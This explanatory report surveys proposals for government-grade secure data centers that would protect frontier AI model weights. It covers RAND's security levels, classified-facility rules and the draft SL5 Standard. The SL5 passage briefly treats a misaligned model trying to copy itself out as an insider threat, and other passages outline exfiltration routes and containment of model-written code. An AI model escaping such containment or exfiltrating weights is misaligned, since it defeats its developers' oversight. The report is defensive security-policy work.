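# Proposals for government-grade secure data centers for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

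## What a government-grade data center would be

A government-grade data center for frontier AI is a proposed facility that would guard the most capable AI models roughly as the United States guards its classified intelligence. Since 2023, think tanks, an industry task force and two US administrations have proposed versions of it. All are described as highly secure, but they range from a shielded building with no outside network connection to a lease on federal land with some security conditions attached. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) reported a lack of established standards or best practices specifically for AI data center security.

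### What a thief would be after

A large AI model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is a fairly short program that specifies which calculations to do and in what order. The weights are an enormous table of numbers used in those calculations. They start out random, and the model produces gibberish. Training adjusts them using massive amounts of text and other data until the output becomes useful, so the model's abilities are stored in the weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the policy research organization RAND that supplied much of the vocabulary of the later debate, a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which can fit on a few portable drives.

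RAND argues for protecting the weights mostly on grounds of cost. Someone without them has to gather the data, repeat the research and pay for the computing, which published estimates put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a copy needs only the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights, and hardware to run it, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). These are 2024 figures for models now long surpassed, and the running cost assumes that the thief can get enough suitable chips, which is harder for a criminal gang than for a large state. But the argument holds as long as copying a model costs far less than developing one. A thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring, and nobody can recall a leaked file. RAND counted one known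 leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably a second, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French firm Mistral in 2024.

Weights are also easier to protect than almost anything else an AI company owns. They are too big to memorize, and most people who work with a model need to use it but not to read the weight file, so a company can put the file behind an interface that resists copying. An architecture is harder to protect because many engineers need to know it and it is small enough for them to remember when they leave. Training data often comes from public sources.

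Even a government-grade data center would not stop every way of getting a model. In a distillation attack, as Guo and Tomlinson describe it, the attacker poses as a customer, sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. The data center also can't stop people from leaving with research ideas in their memory, or protect models whose developer has chosen to publish the weights.

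### What the building holds

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone contains the accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, and the fast links that let thousands of them work as one machine. While a model runs, its weights sit in memory packaged beside these chips. The storage zone holds training data and checkpoints, the saved states from which a training run can resume after a crash. At this scale hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a long run leaves many copies of nearly finished weights in storage, and technicians with spare parts need regular access to the machines.

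In the access zone, a gateway takes in customers' requests and returns the model's answers, and other equipment brings in outside data. Administrators work from the management zone, which reaches every server through a small separate processor called a baseboard management controller. The controller can restart or reconfigure the server independently of the operating system. This makes it a valuable target for intruders, because most security software runs a layer above it.

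Data centers also have outside connections other than those to customers. Some companies train one model across several sites; Microsoft, for example, links data centers with dedicated long-distance fiber. Many data centers rent capacity to several tenants at once, who have to trust one another's isolation as well as the operator. Guo and Tomlinson list employees, contractors, administrators and AI agents as possible insider threats, including agents because one working inside the system has an insider's access.

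Data centers for frontier AI are large. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cited reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts, and that Microsoft and OpenAI had planned a single site that would draw up to 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear plants.

The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. The rules for classified facilities are most useful in those areas.

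### Rules for rooms

The best-known of those rules concern sensitive compartmented information (SCI), intelligence that the government divides into compartments and shows only to people approved for each one. A high clearance alone is not enough to see it. SCI belongs in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Other classified material, including Top Secret, does not automatically need one. Fisher (2026), a security manager at the contractor Honeywell Aerospace, writes in *Modernizing the Secure Area* that the Defense Department's less demanding Open Storage Area is the most common type of secure room.

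The governing directive is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) in 2010. It allows people to process, store, use or discuss sensitive compartmented information (SCI) only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) that has already been accredited. The head of an intelligence agency or component may accredit a SCIF or delegate that power to a named Accrediting Official. That official may request a waiver of the rules, but someone else must decide whether to grant it. Other intelligence agencies may also use a SCIF that was accredited without a waiver, so the rules have to be uniform.

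The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) covers how to build such a facility. The Accrediting Official approves the design and a construction security plan before anyone awards a contract. The builders should be US companies employing US citizens, with extra precautions where they are not. The standard wall is three layers of gypsum board on studs, with sound-deadening fill and sealant in every gap. If material stays out in the open and no outer layer of security surrounds the room, the builder adds steel mesh or plywood. One option for vaults is eight inches of reinforced concrete.

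The US government's TEMPEST rules cover signals that leak from electronic equipment. The equipment gives off faint radio signals and sends others along power lines and pipes, and an eavesdropper can sometimes use them to reconstruct what the machine is doing. The remedies are shielding, filters on cables, and distance between wires that carry secrets and wires that do not. Fisher describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that radio waves cannot leave. But under the 2021 specifications, a certified TEMPEST authority reviews each plan, partly against classified lists of threats, and orders shielding only where the signals would still be too strong at the edge of the space that the site can inspect.

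The requirements for SCIFs may be changing. According to Fisher, a January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence gave all SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705. This would end a provision of the 2010 directive that let older rooms keep operating under the rules they were last accredited under. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, described a "new ICD-705" with shielding built into walls, ceilings and doors, and expected many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild. According to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, the counterintelligence center in May 2026 withdrew the compliance plans that contractors had based their 2028 schedules on, but still expected tighter security. All three accounts come from companies that run such rooms or advise those who do, and the claim that the directive has been rewritten should be treated with caution until an official text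 confirms it. Until then, a promise to build "to ICD 705" is ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

### Rules for computers

A separate family of rules governs the computer systems inside the room. The table sets both families side by side.

| Rulebook | Information it protects | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 and its technical specifications | Classified: SCI | Construction, alarms, entry and accreditation of rooms and buildings |
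| TEMPEST | Mainly classified | Signals that leak from equipment and wiring |
| CNSSI 1253 | National security systems: all classified ones and some unclassified | Which controls from NIST's catalog a system needs |
| Impact Level 6 (IL6) | Classified, up to Secret | Cloud services for the Defense Department |
| NIST SP 800-53 | No single category | The catalog of controls from which other rulebooks choose |
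| FedRAMP High | Unclassified federal data whose loss would do severe harm | Cloud services for federal agencies |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Controlled unclassified information | Contractors' own systems |
| CMMC | Unclassified information held by defense contractors | Proof that the contractor follows the rules |

SP 800-53, which underlies most of the others, is a catalog of controls, many with blanks for the organization to fill in. One control calls for two people to authorize certain commands, but the organization decides which commands. Another calls for a vestibule with interlocking doors at locations the organization chooses. An outsider therefore learns very little from a firm's claim to follow SP 800-53 unless the firm also says which controls it picked and how it filled in the blanks. FedRAMP High is one selection of these controls, for cloud services that hold the government's most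 sensitive unclassified data. IL6 goes further and builds on both FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253, the instruction for national security systems. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan to build on IL6.

SP 800-171 is the usual standard for contractors' own computers. It protects controlled unclassified information, which is material such as technical drawings that is not secret but that rules require contractors to protect. For years contractors largely assessed their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Defense Department began writing into contracts in November 2025, adds checks. Contractors still assess themselves at the lowest level, but outside assessors cover much of the middle level and government assessors cover the top.

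Before June 2026, NIST's standards did not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approved. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) reversed that default, so these systems must now meet or exceed NIST's standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) provides otherwise. It also ordered a review of every existing CNSS instruction, with rescissions and revisions due about six months after the memorandum, so it may not be clear until the end of 2026 whether CNSSI 1253 will be kept, revised or rescinded. These requirements may also apply to commercial operators, since the National Law Review lists cloud service providers among the common types of national security system.

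None of these rulebooks covers a company's model weights by default. Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Controlled unclassified information likewise includes only material held by the government or on its behalf. Data on nuclear weapons design is an exception, because a statute restricts it no matter who creates it. Weights that a private firm trains with its own money for its own customers are a trade secret. Every proposal to protect them like state secrets must therefore give a reason why the firm has to comply.

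### Federal land, federal ownership, accreditation and imitation

Four arrangements get run together in this debate, and a company can have any one of them without the rest.

If a data center is on federal land, the government is its landlord. The tenant may own everything built on the land, and the lease sets the security requirements the tenant must meet. If a data center is government-owned, the government holds title to the building, but a contractor may still run it, as contractors do at most of the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories. Neither federal land nor government ownership is enough to make a room fit for classified work.

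A facility becomes a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) through accreditation, regardless of who owns it. AFCEA, an association for defense and intelligence technology, points out that the industry partner owns a contractor's SCIF, even though people may speak as if the sponsoring agency did. But a company cannot start the accreditation process alone, and without classified work it has no basis for accreditation. Adamo Security's *An overview of what’s required for the construction*, a guide from a firm that sells such rooms, lists a US government sponsor as one of the two key requirements. The sponsor shows, usually through a contract, that the company needs access to classified information.

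The remaining option is a private building that follows the rules for classified facilities without government accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues propose this, with the company's own security chief in the accrediting role. Some manufacturers sell prefabricated rooms that they advertise as built to SCIF standards and ready for accreditation, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns buyers that these claims may prove untrue. I-beams and shielding work just as well without a certificate, but an unaccredited building lacks an inspector who does not work for the owner, as well as the government's clearances and its classified knowledge of what attackers can do.

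A cloud company might lease land inside the fence of a nuclear site and build a data center there to train AI models. The land would be federal, but the building would not be unless the lease made it so. If no agency had asked for classified work there, the building would have no accreditation. Under the 2021 specifications, the fence would count as "security in depth", a layer that raises the chance of catching an intruder before he reaches the room. Fenced compounds with controlled gates qualify, as do government compounds with a dedicated response force. With the Accrediting Official's consent, such layers can permit a SCIF to have lighter walls or a slower alarm response, up to fifteen minutes, but they do not make a building a SCIF.

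The fence helps against burglars. It may also help against eavesdropping on signals, if the site controls a wide area of land around the hall. It does nothing against an attacker who comes in over the fiber, an administrator who copies a file, or a chip that someone altered before delivery. The tenant also brings in many workers of its own, from electricians to chip technicians, and somebody has to vet them.

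If an intelligence agency then rents one room in the hall for its own work, that room can become a SCIF, with its own walls, door and alarm. The rest of the hall would not change. A press release could announce an accredited facility on a nuclear site, but the accreditation would cover perhaps one percent of the floor.

### Eight questions for any proposal

1. Which attacker does it name? Protection is only ever enough against someone in particular. The usual yardsticks are RAND's Security Levels 4 and 5, which refer to the cyber operations of leading states.

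2. What must the building be like, and who may build it? Some features cannot wait. A company that decides it needs a continuous shielded enclosure after the servers are running has a rebuilding project.

3. Does it deal with emanations? A proposal may adopt TEMPEST in full, adopt shielding for some equipment only, or pass over the subject.

4. How far does it cut the facility off from outside networks? An air gap is the strongest answer, but RAND took it as given that common uses of these models require constant availability online. A facility for training or internal research has more room to disconnect.

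5. Who vets the staff, and how? A firm can run background checks and interviews. It cannot issue a government clearance.

6. What does it require of suppliers? Guo and Tomlinson describe risks in hardware from around the world and in software as well: in December 2022 attackers reached users of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, through a malicious component called torchtriton.

7. Who inspects the result and decides that it passes? The answer could be the company itself, a paid auditor or a government official, and their incentives differ.

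8. Whom does it bind, and who pays? A voluntary standard binds nobody, while a lease binds one tenant. IFP argues that firms underinvest in security because they are racing each other, and whoever spends on defenses against state hackers risks falling behind. If so, a proposal that leaves the bill with each firm's conscience has a hole in it, however good its walls.

### The proposals by date

- 2023: RAND publishes its interim report on securing model weights.
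- 2024: RAND's final report sets out five security levels, with measures for each.
- January 2025: President Biden signs an executive order that opens federal land to AI data centers and attaches a first set of security requirements.
- 2025: IFP proposes Special Compute Zones, where firms would get help with power and permits in return for security commitments.
- July 2025: The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.
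- July 2025: The Department of Energy selects four of its sites for private AI data centers and power plants.
- 2026: RAND publishes its design for a secure inference data center, a Security Level 5 facility that only runs finished models.
- March 2026: The SL5 Task Force, an industry group, releases version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard.
- July 2026: NIST puts out its draft analysis of AI data center security, with comments open until September 25.

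## RAND's Security Levels 4 and 5

RAND's five security levels rank systems by the strongest attacker they could keep from stealing a model's weights. An interim report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and others came out in 2023. They had identified about 40 attack methods, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The final report of 2024 lists 38, five categories of attacker, and a set of protective measures for each level. Security Levels 4 and 5 (SL4 and SL5) are the ones meant to defend against attacks by states.

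### How RAND built the scale

RAND (2024) relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

The researchers listed ways to reach model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. They included a method if they found a documented real-world case, if several experts vouched for cases that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The experts then estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average tech company with only basic security. Scores ran from 1, for a chance of up to 20 percent, to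 5, for more than 80 percent. An attack counted as a success if it made real progress toward the weights, even if the attacker still needed other methods to get them out.

RAND generally uses these scores to decide the level at which a protective measure first appears. In candidate placement, for example, a spy agency trains someone to get hired by the target. RAND scores this at 1 for amateurs, lone professionals and criminal groups, 3 for ordinary state operations and 5 for a state's top priorities, so measures against it belong at SL4 and above. Bribery already scores 4 for criminal groups, so defenses against it start at SL3. RAND counts eight methods that only states could plausibly use, although a summary figure in the same report gives about a dozen.

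The scores are less certain than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of single scores, so RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about hackers and criminals but disagreed much more about states, the attackers that matter for SL4 and SL5. RAND also warns that the scores may be too low, because state operations often go undiscovered for years and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them cheaply.

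### Five attackers, five levels

RAND describes each attacker by the resources behind one operation. The budgets are upper limits.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | What it starts with | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
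| Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
| Leading state group on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
| Top state on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

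An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the very best of them. The same intelligence agency can be the attacker in both definitions. The most capable states can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A company that settles for SL4 is therefore assuming that none of these states will make its model a top-priority target.

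RAND is also less confident about SL5, using "could plausibly be claimed" where the SL4 definition has "can likely". Both definitions cover most attacks rather than all of them. Both also assume that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret, so a company whose own government might use its domestic powers to take the weights has a harder problem than the one the levels address.

### Keeping the weights in

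The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also includes every measure listed for SL1 to SL3. Much of the protection depends on the weights being large, because a terabyte is a lot of data to smuggle out.

From SL3 upward, RAND would bar everyone, however senior, from freely reading the weight file on a connected machine. Staff could use an approved interface that returns only a model's answers or other limited output. They could also work with the weights directly on an isolated computer, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave, or run their own code on a server that releases data very slowly, for example less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Making a full copy would require approval from several people, including a senior executive.

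Not all of RAND's illustrations of the slow server fit that 1 percent. In one, each researcher may take out a gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts, which for a one-terabyte model adds up to 60 percent of the weights in a year. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a compressed copy can still perform well and part of some models may be enough to be dangerous. On that assumption, a thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take the useful part within two months.

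At SL4 the limit covers every continuous outgoing connection and is built into the hardware, for instance with cables of limited capacity. RAND tentatively suggests a limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year and says the threshold needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, this is about 1,600 characters of plain text per second, which might be enough for one server but not for a whole data center serving the public. RAND allows a company to draw the protected boundary around a single device instead, which makes the limit easier to meet. But a thief with access to twenty such devices could then take a different 5 percent of the weights from each and have them all within a year. The experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

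SL5 offers two ways to store weights. One is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects companies to use for training and for research that needs direct access. Data leaves it rarely, on encrypted media too small to hold more than 1 percent of the weights, and only after several people have reviewed the transfer. Transfers may total no more than 50 gigabytes a month. For a one-terabyte model, this cap is looser than the SL4 limit, so the protection comes more from the reviews than from the cap.

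An isolated network can't serve customers over the internet, so RAND proposed a new kind of device for that purpose, modeled on the hardware security modules that banks and certificate authorities use for cryptographic keys. These modules perform operations with a key without revealing it. The AI version would hold the weights inside a tamperproof enclosure, answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but have no way to output the weights. If the device were not powerful enough for training, the company would train the model on the isolated network, load the weights into the device there, and take only the device outside. RAND knew of no existing version, and it did not resolve how thousands of chips could exchange weights during training without creating a way to steal them.

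### Trusting the machines

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Requests would reach the protected system only through simple, specialized chips that cannot run arbitrary code. Security logs would leave through data diodes, so an intruder on the monitored side could not edit them afterward.

SL4 also includes confidential computing, which shields data even from the machine that hosts it. A protected area of the chip would create an encryption key and keep it there. Only audited code could run in that area, and it would decrypt the weights and release only the answer it calculates. The experts strongly agreed that confidential computing was valuable. But in mid-2024 it was not ready for production on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

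SL5 adds formal verification, a mathematical proof that a critical component does what its design specifies. It also adds defenses against side channels, which leak information through how a machine behaves, such as how long each calculation takes, rather than through its output. Calculations must therefore take the same time whatever the values of the weights, and outside connections carry deliberate noise and delays.

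### Guards, staff and suppliers

At SL3, anyone entering from the street must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach the machines. At SL4, people and electronic systems watch every route at all times, and phones, laptops and other digital devices are not allowed inside. Even two people together need further approval to enter. At SL5, the guards are armed, and authorized staff never work on the system alone. Inspectors check the equipment about once a week for drill holes, hidden surveillance devices and swapped cables.

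RAND's measures for staff start with background checks on all employees at SL3, screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems, and caps on access. At most 100 people may use the slow server, 50 may work with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some experts said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, but others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

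At SL4, everyone with access to the company's internal systems would come under an insider-threat program like the one the government requires for classified data. People with direct access to the weights would come under something like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the Defense Department uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also wants the company to vet its investors, since they can press for access. At SL5, senior executives and people who handle sensitive material would get physical protection and help from counterintelligence.

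The requirements for suppliers may be the hardest for a company to meet alone. At SL4, only approved applications may run on machines with access to the weights, and RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. SL4 also requires an audit of the code inside every piece of hardware, and AI chips and network cards are a particularly large gap. At SL5, the company must either build its own software and hardware or get them from exceptionally trustworthy sources, such as a short list of suppliers from the national security community.

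Testing also gets tougher. At SL3, an elite outside team that has the system's design, its code and an employee's login tries to break in. At SL4, the team must have a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. To test the protected system's isolation, the company also plants software inside it that keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet. The company's security team has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have direct experience of capable state hackers. At SL5, a dedicated group searches for zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

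RAND also asks for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer must hold even if all the others fail, and testers attack each one separately. The doubling looks like a rule of thumb, since RAND gives no calculation for it.

### What companies could do in a year, and what they could not

In 2024 RAND listed urgent steps and thought companies could take most of them within about a year if they made them a priority. It advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access and harden the interfaces. It also recommended starting insider-threat programs, building overlapping defenses and hiring outside testers skilled enough to imitate real attackers. The list included confidential computing, which RAND called harder than the other steps.

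Other measures might take about five years: physical limits on bandwidth, completely isolated networks, and special hardware for serving a model without exposing its weights. Limiting bandwidth requires little new technology, but running an AI company within that limit is difficult. The special hardware still had to be developed, and without it SL5 offered no way to protect a model that serves the public. RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. For SL4, it suspected that standard cloud services would not be enough, though a more specialized service might be.

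### What RAND took from the classified rulebook

RAND borrows more government security rules at higher levels. At SL3 it includes the contractor rules in NIST SP 800-171 and, once final, the top level of CMMC. At SL4 it adds the controls of FedRAMP High, the two insider programs and the Defense Department's guidelines on foreign ownership. It recommends using those guidelines to decide which investors to vet. At this level, staff must also treat details of the security system as sensitive information and discuss them only in secure places.

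At SL4, the machines need a room without untrusted devices, away from windows and from thin walls with strangers on the other side, but the room does not have to be a SCIF. RAND says these precautions stop only the simplest eavesdropping on stray signals.

At SL5, any system that holds the weights or can access them needs protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI information. RAND cites the 2021 technical specifications for SCIFs for part of this requirement and tells companies to consult the relevant government bodies about the rest. SL5 therefore includes SCIF-grade construction by reference, although RAND writes no rules of its own for walls or alarms. RAND does not list government clearances among its measures for staff. "Equivalent" protection could include an equivalent background investigation, but RAND does not specify this.

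Under RAND's framework, an outside firm tests the system from SL2 upward, but "[a]ccreditation by the government is not necessary." This leaves a gap at SL5, because a company without a government sponsor may have no way to see the classified threat lists used in TEMPEST reviews. It could follow all the public specifications and still not know whether it had reached the equivalent of TS/SCI.

RAND's 2024 levels cover only the confidentiality of weights, not tampering or sabotage. Classified practice also protects ideas and conversations. In 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* introduced a parallel scale for research methods.

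### A benchmark is not a standard

RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Each level is defined by the attackers it should mostly stop, and the listed measures are only an estimate of the minimum needed to stop them. A company could complete the SL4 list and still have its weights stolen in a way nobody had anticipated, or it could stop the same attackers with different measures. RAND also doesn't say which models need which level, or whether a given model needs protection at all.

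A separate RAND study looked at how nuclear, chemical, and health care regulators get companies to follow security rules. It identified four necessary elements: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The 2024 benchmarks supply only a draft of the security requirements, so a company that announces it has reached SL4 is relying on its own assessment.

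RAND's experts disagreed about what would work at the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. Most of the extra money spent on SL4 and SL5 would be wasted if the first group is right, and no amount of money could achieve SL5 if the second group is. RAND looked for reasonable compromises between these views, which is sensible for a first draft but doesn't show who is right. Ordinary testing can't settle the question either, because a hired team doesn't have a billion dollars or a state's secret tools. The SL5 Standard and the facility design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* make the benchmark more specific, but the same uncertainty applies to them.

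### Where the developers stand

RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier AI organizations had not yet comprehensively taken the urgent steps on its list. Most of those steps belong to SL3, so the industry as a whole had probably not reached that level. RAND did not grade companies by name.

Company statements are hard to place on the scale. For example, VentureBeat quoted an October 2023 post in which OpenAI said it was still investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, and that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft.

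Promises about future models are a little more specific. Nevo reviewed some of them in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay published by IFP. By his reading, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders, for a model that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo is the first author of RAND's report and was arguing for a government program, so these are an advocate's readings, not the companies' own ratings. A company's defenses may also be better or worse than the minimum it has promised.

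The size of a company's security team is rougher evidence of its security level. An undated page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts Anthropic's team at a few dozen people, with plans to double it soon. RAND's figure for SL3 is two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger, and its figure for SL4 is about 100 people. A company with 100 security staff could still have dozens of other measures to carry out. None of this evidence establishes that any developer has reached SL4.

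### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo wants the government to develop what companies would need for SL5. The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the work over two to three years. His aims go beyond the RAND report's, since he also wants to prevent malicious modification and sabotage of AI systems.

In the table, CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency, CAISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DARPA is the Defense Department's advanced research agency, and NSF is the National Science Foundation.

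| Area | Main tasks | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the code that AI companies depend on, rewrite insecure parts, make formal verification usable by non-specialists | National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Share government technology against tampering and stray signals, develop secure AI hardware, map supply chains and possibly stockpile parts | CISA, CAISI, DARPA, NSF, Commerce |
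| Personnel | Develop screening and access controls, give staff a clear way to report threats | CISA, CAISI, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, build pilots, then build full-scale data centers | CAISI, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Commerce |
| Support for the whole effort | Attack important AI systems every quarter as an exercise, share intelligence on threats, speed up clearances | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

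The facilities are the expensive part. According to Nevo, no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against one of the most capable states. The government would first study whether existing sites could be converted. The Defense or Energy Department would then build small pilots that run finished models but do no large-scale training. Full-scale facilities would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo gives no total for the other four areas.

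He expects the objection that companies will protect such valuable property anyway, and answers that they bear only part of the damage from a breach. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in the meantime. Like IFP, he also blames the race between companies. The argument is strongest for SL5, where the costs are enormous and much of the harm would fall on other people, and weaker for basic measures against criminals, which companies have good commercial reasons to take.

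Another practical obstacle is that stricter employee screening may require exceptions to employment law. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for such exceptions. The government has also declined in the past to share some of its anti-tampering technology. Nevo responds to doubts that so many agencies could work together by arguing that each task would be worth doing on its own.

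The objection Nevo takes most seriously is that security would slow American AI down. He proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which he calls "optionality". Research on secure chips would take little of developers' time. But many of the measures in RAND's benchmark are working practices, and a company that had never trained a model on an isolated network could not switch to one in a week. Switching would also not recover weights that had already been stolen. Nevo's pilots are a partial answer, since in an emergency they could house models that turned out after training to need protection, provided the models were small enough and few enough to fit.

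## Two designs for a data center at Security Level 5

In 2026 two groups turned RAND's description of Security Level 5 (SL5) into designs for a facility. The SL5 Task Force released a draft standard in March for companies that train and study their own frontier models. In August RAND published a narrower design for a data center that only runs finished models and gives up much of its flexibility for security.

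### Who wrote the SL5 Standard, and for what

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit effort that started in March 2025. In *Security*, a talk from that May, Thiergart (2025) described it as a group of about 40 people led by her and Philip Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. By the time of the draft, the technical side had 100 members from frontier AI companies, government security and data center operators. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, but add that these people do not necessarily endorse the contents. The draft does not commit any company to follow it.

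The Task Force wants frontier AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough time to change passwords and working practices, but not to put up a shielded building or design a new chip. Version 0.1 of the standard therefore covers only requirements with long lead times. Most controls in existing high-security rulebooks are also necessary for SL5, but the draft leaves them for later versions, so a company could meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still be well short of SL5.

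The main user Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is a company close to fully automating its AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best model in-house than from selling access to it, and they expect foreign states to want that model badly. They cite OpenAI's forecast that it will have automated researchers by 2028, which leaves little or no spare time in their own schedule. On its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not be ready when companies reach this point. The delay matters more because, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, operators are building AI data centers at an unprecedented rate, and these are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

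The draft protects more than RAND's 2024 levels did. It mainly protects "covered models", those that pass a capability threshold set by the company. It also protects research and software that would help a rival build something comparable. It covers the data going into the models because an attacker could poison it, and the models' outputs because an attacker could use them to train an imitation. The aim is to prevent sabotage and disruption as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider threat, but they leave most measures specific to that threat for a later version.

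The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls, that fills in some of the catalog's blanks and adds guidance. For example, the catalog lets each organization choose where to put vestibules, while the overlay calls for them at every entrance and exit of a protected zone. The overlay leaves other blanks partly open. Two people must approve sensitive operations on covered models, and at least one of them must hold the highest level of trust, but the company decides exactly which commands count as sensitive. NIST (2026) put the overlay on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data center security, with Thiergart as the speaker.

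### Red Zones, Black Zones and Weight Enclaves

An SL5 site has two kinds of space, Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone follows the construction rules for SCIFs, and computers there may process or store protected information. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. The two can share a building, so a company could put its reception desk and ordinary office computers in a Black Zone down the hall from the servers.

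The SL5 Network includes all the protected machines and all the places from which people use them. It has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several sites joined by encrypted links, and Thiergart and colleagues give an office in San Francisco as an example. Every such office must be a Red Zone, so a researcher could not log in from home and would have to work in a windowless shielded room.

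Inside the SL5 Network, the Weight Enclaves hold the covered models and everything that needs direct access to their weights, including training, running the model, fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations). Only tested and cryptographically signed software may run there. Researchers may not code interactively, running a few lines and checking the result before writing more. To examine a model's internals, they must write the program elsewhere and have it tested and signed before sending it in.

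The rest of the SL5 Network has looser restrictions, because research would otherwise stop. If a covered model designs an experiment and writes code for it, the code leaves the enclave and runs in a confined environment on the wider network, with few privileges and without full human review. The results go back to the model in the enclave. If the code is malicious, it is on a machine that holds no covered weights and has no route to the internet. This is the most useful idea in the draft, because it reserves the harshest restrictions for the machines that hold the most valuable files.

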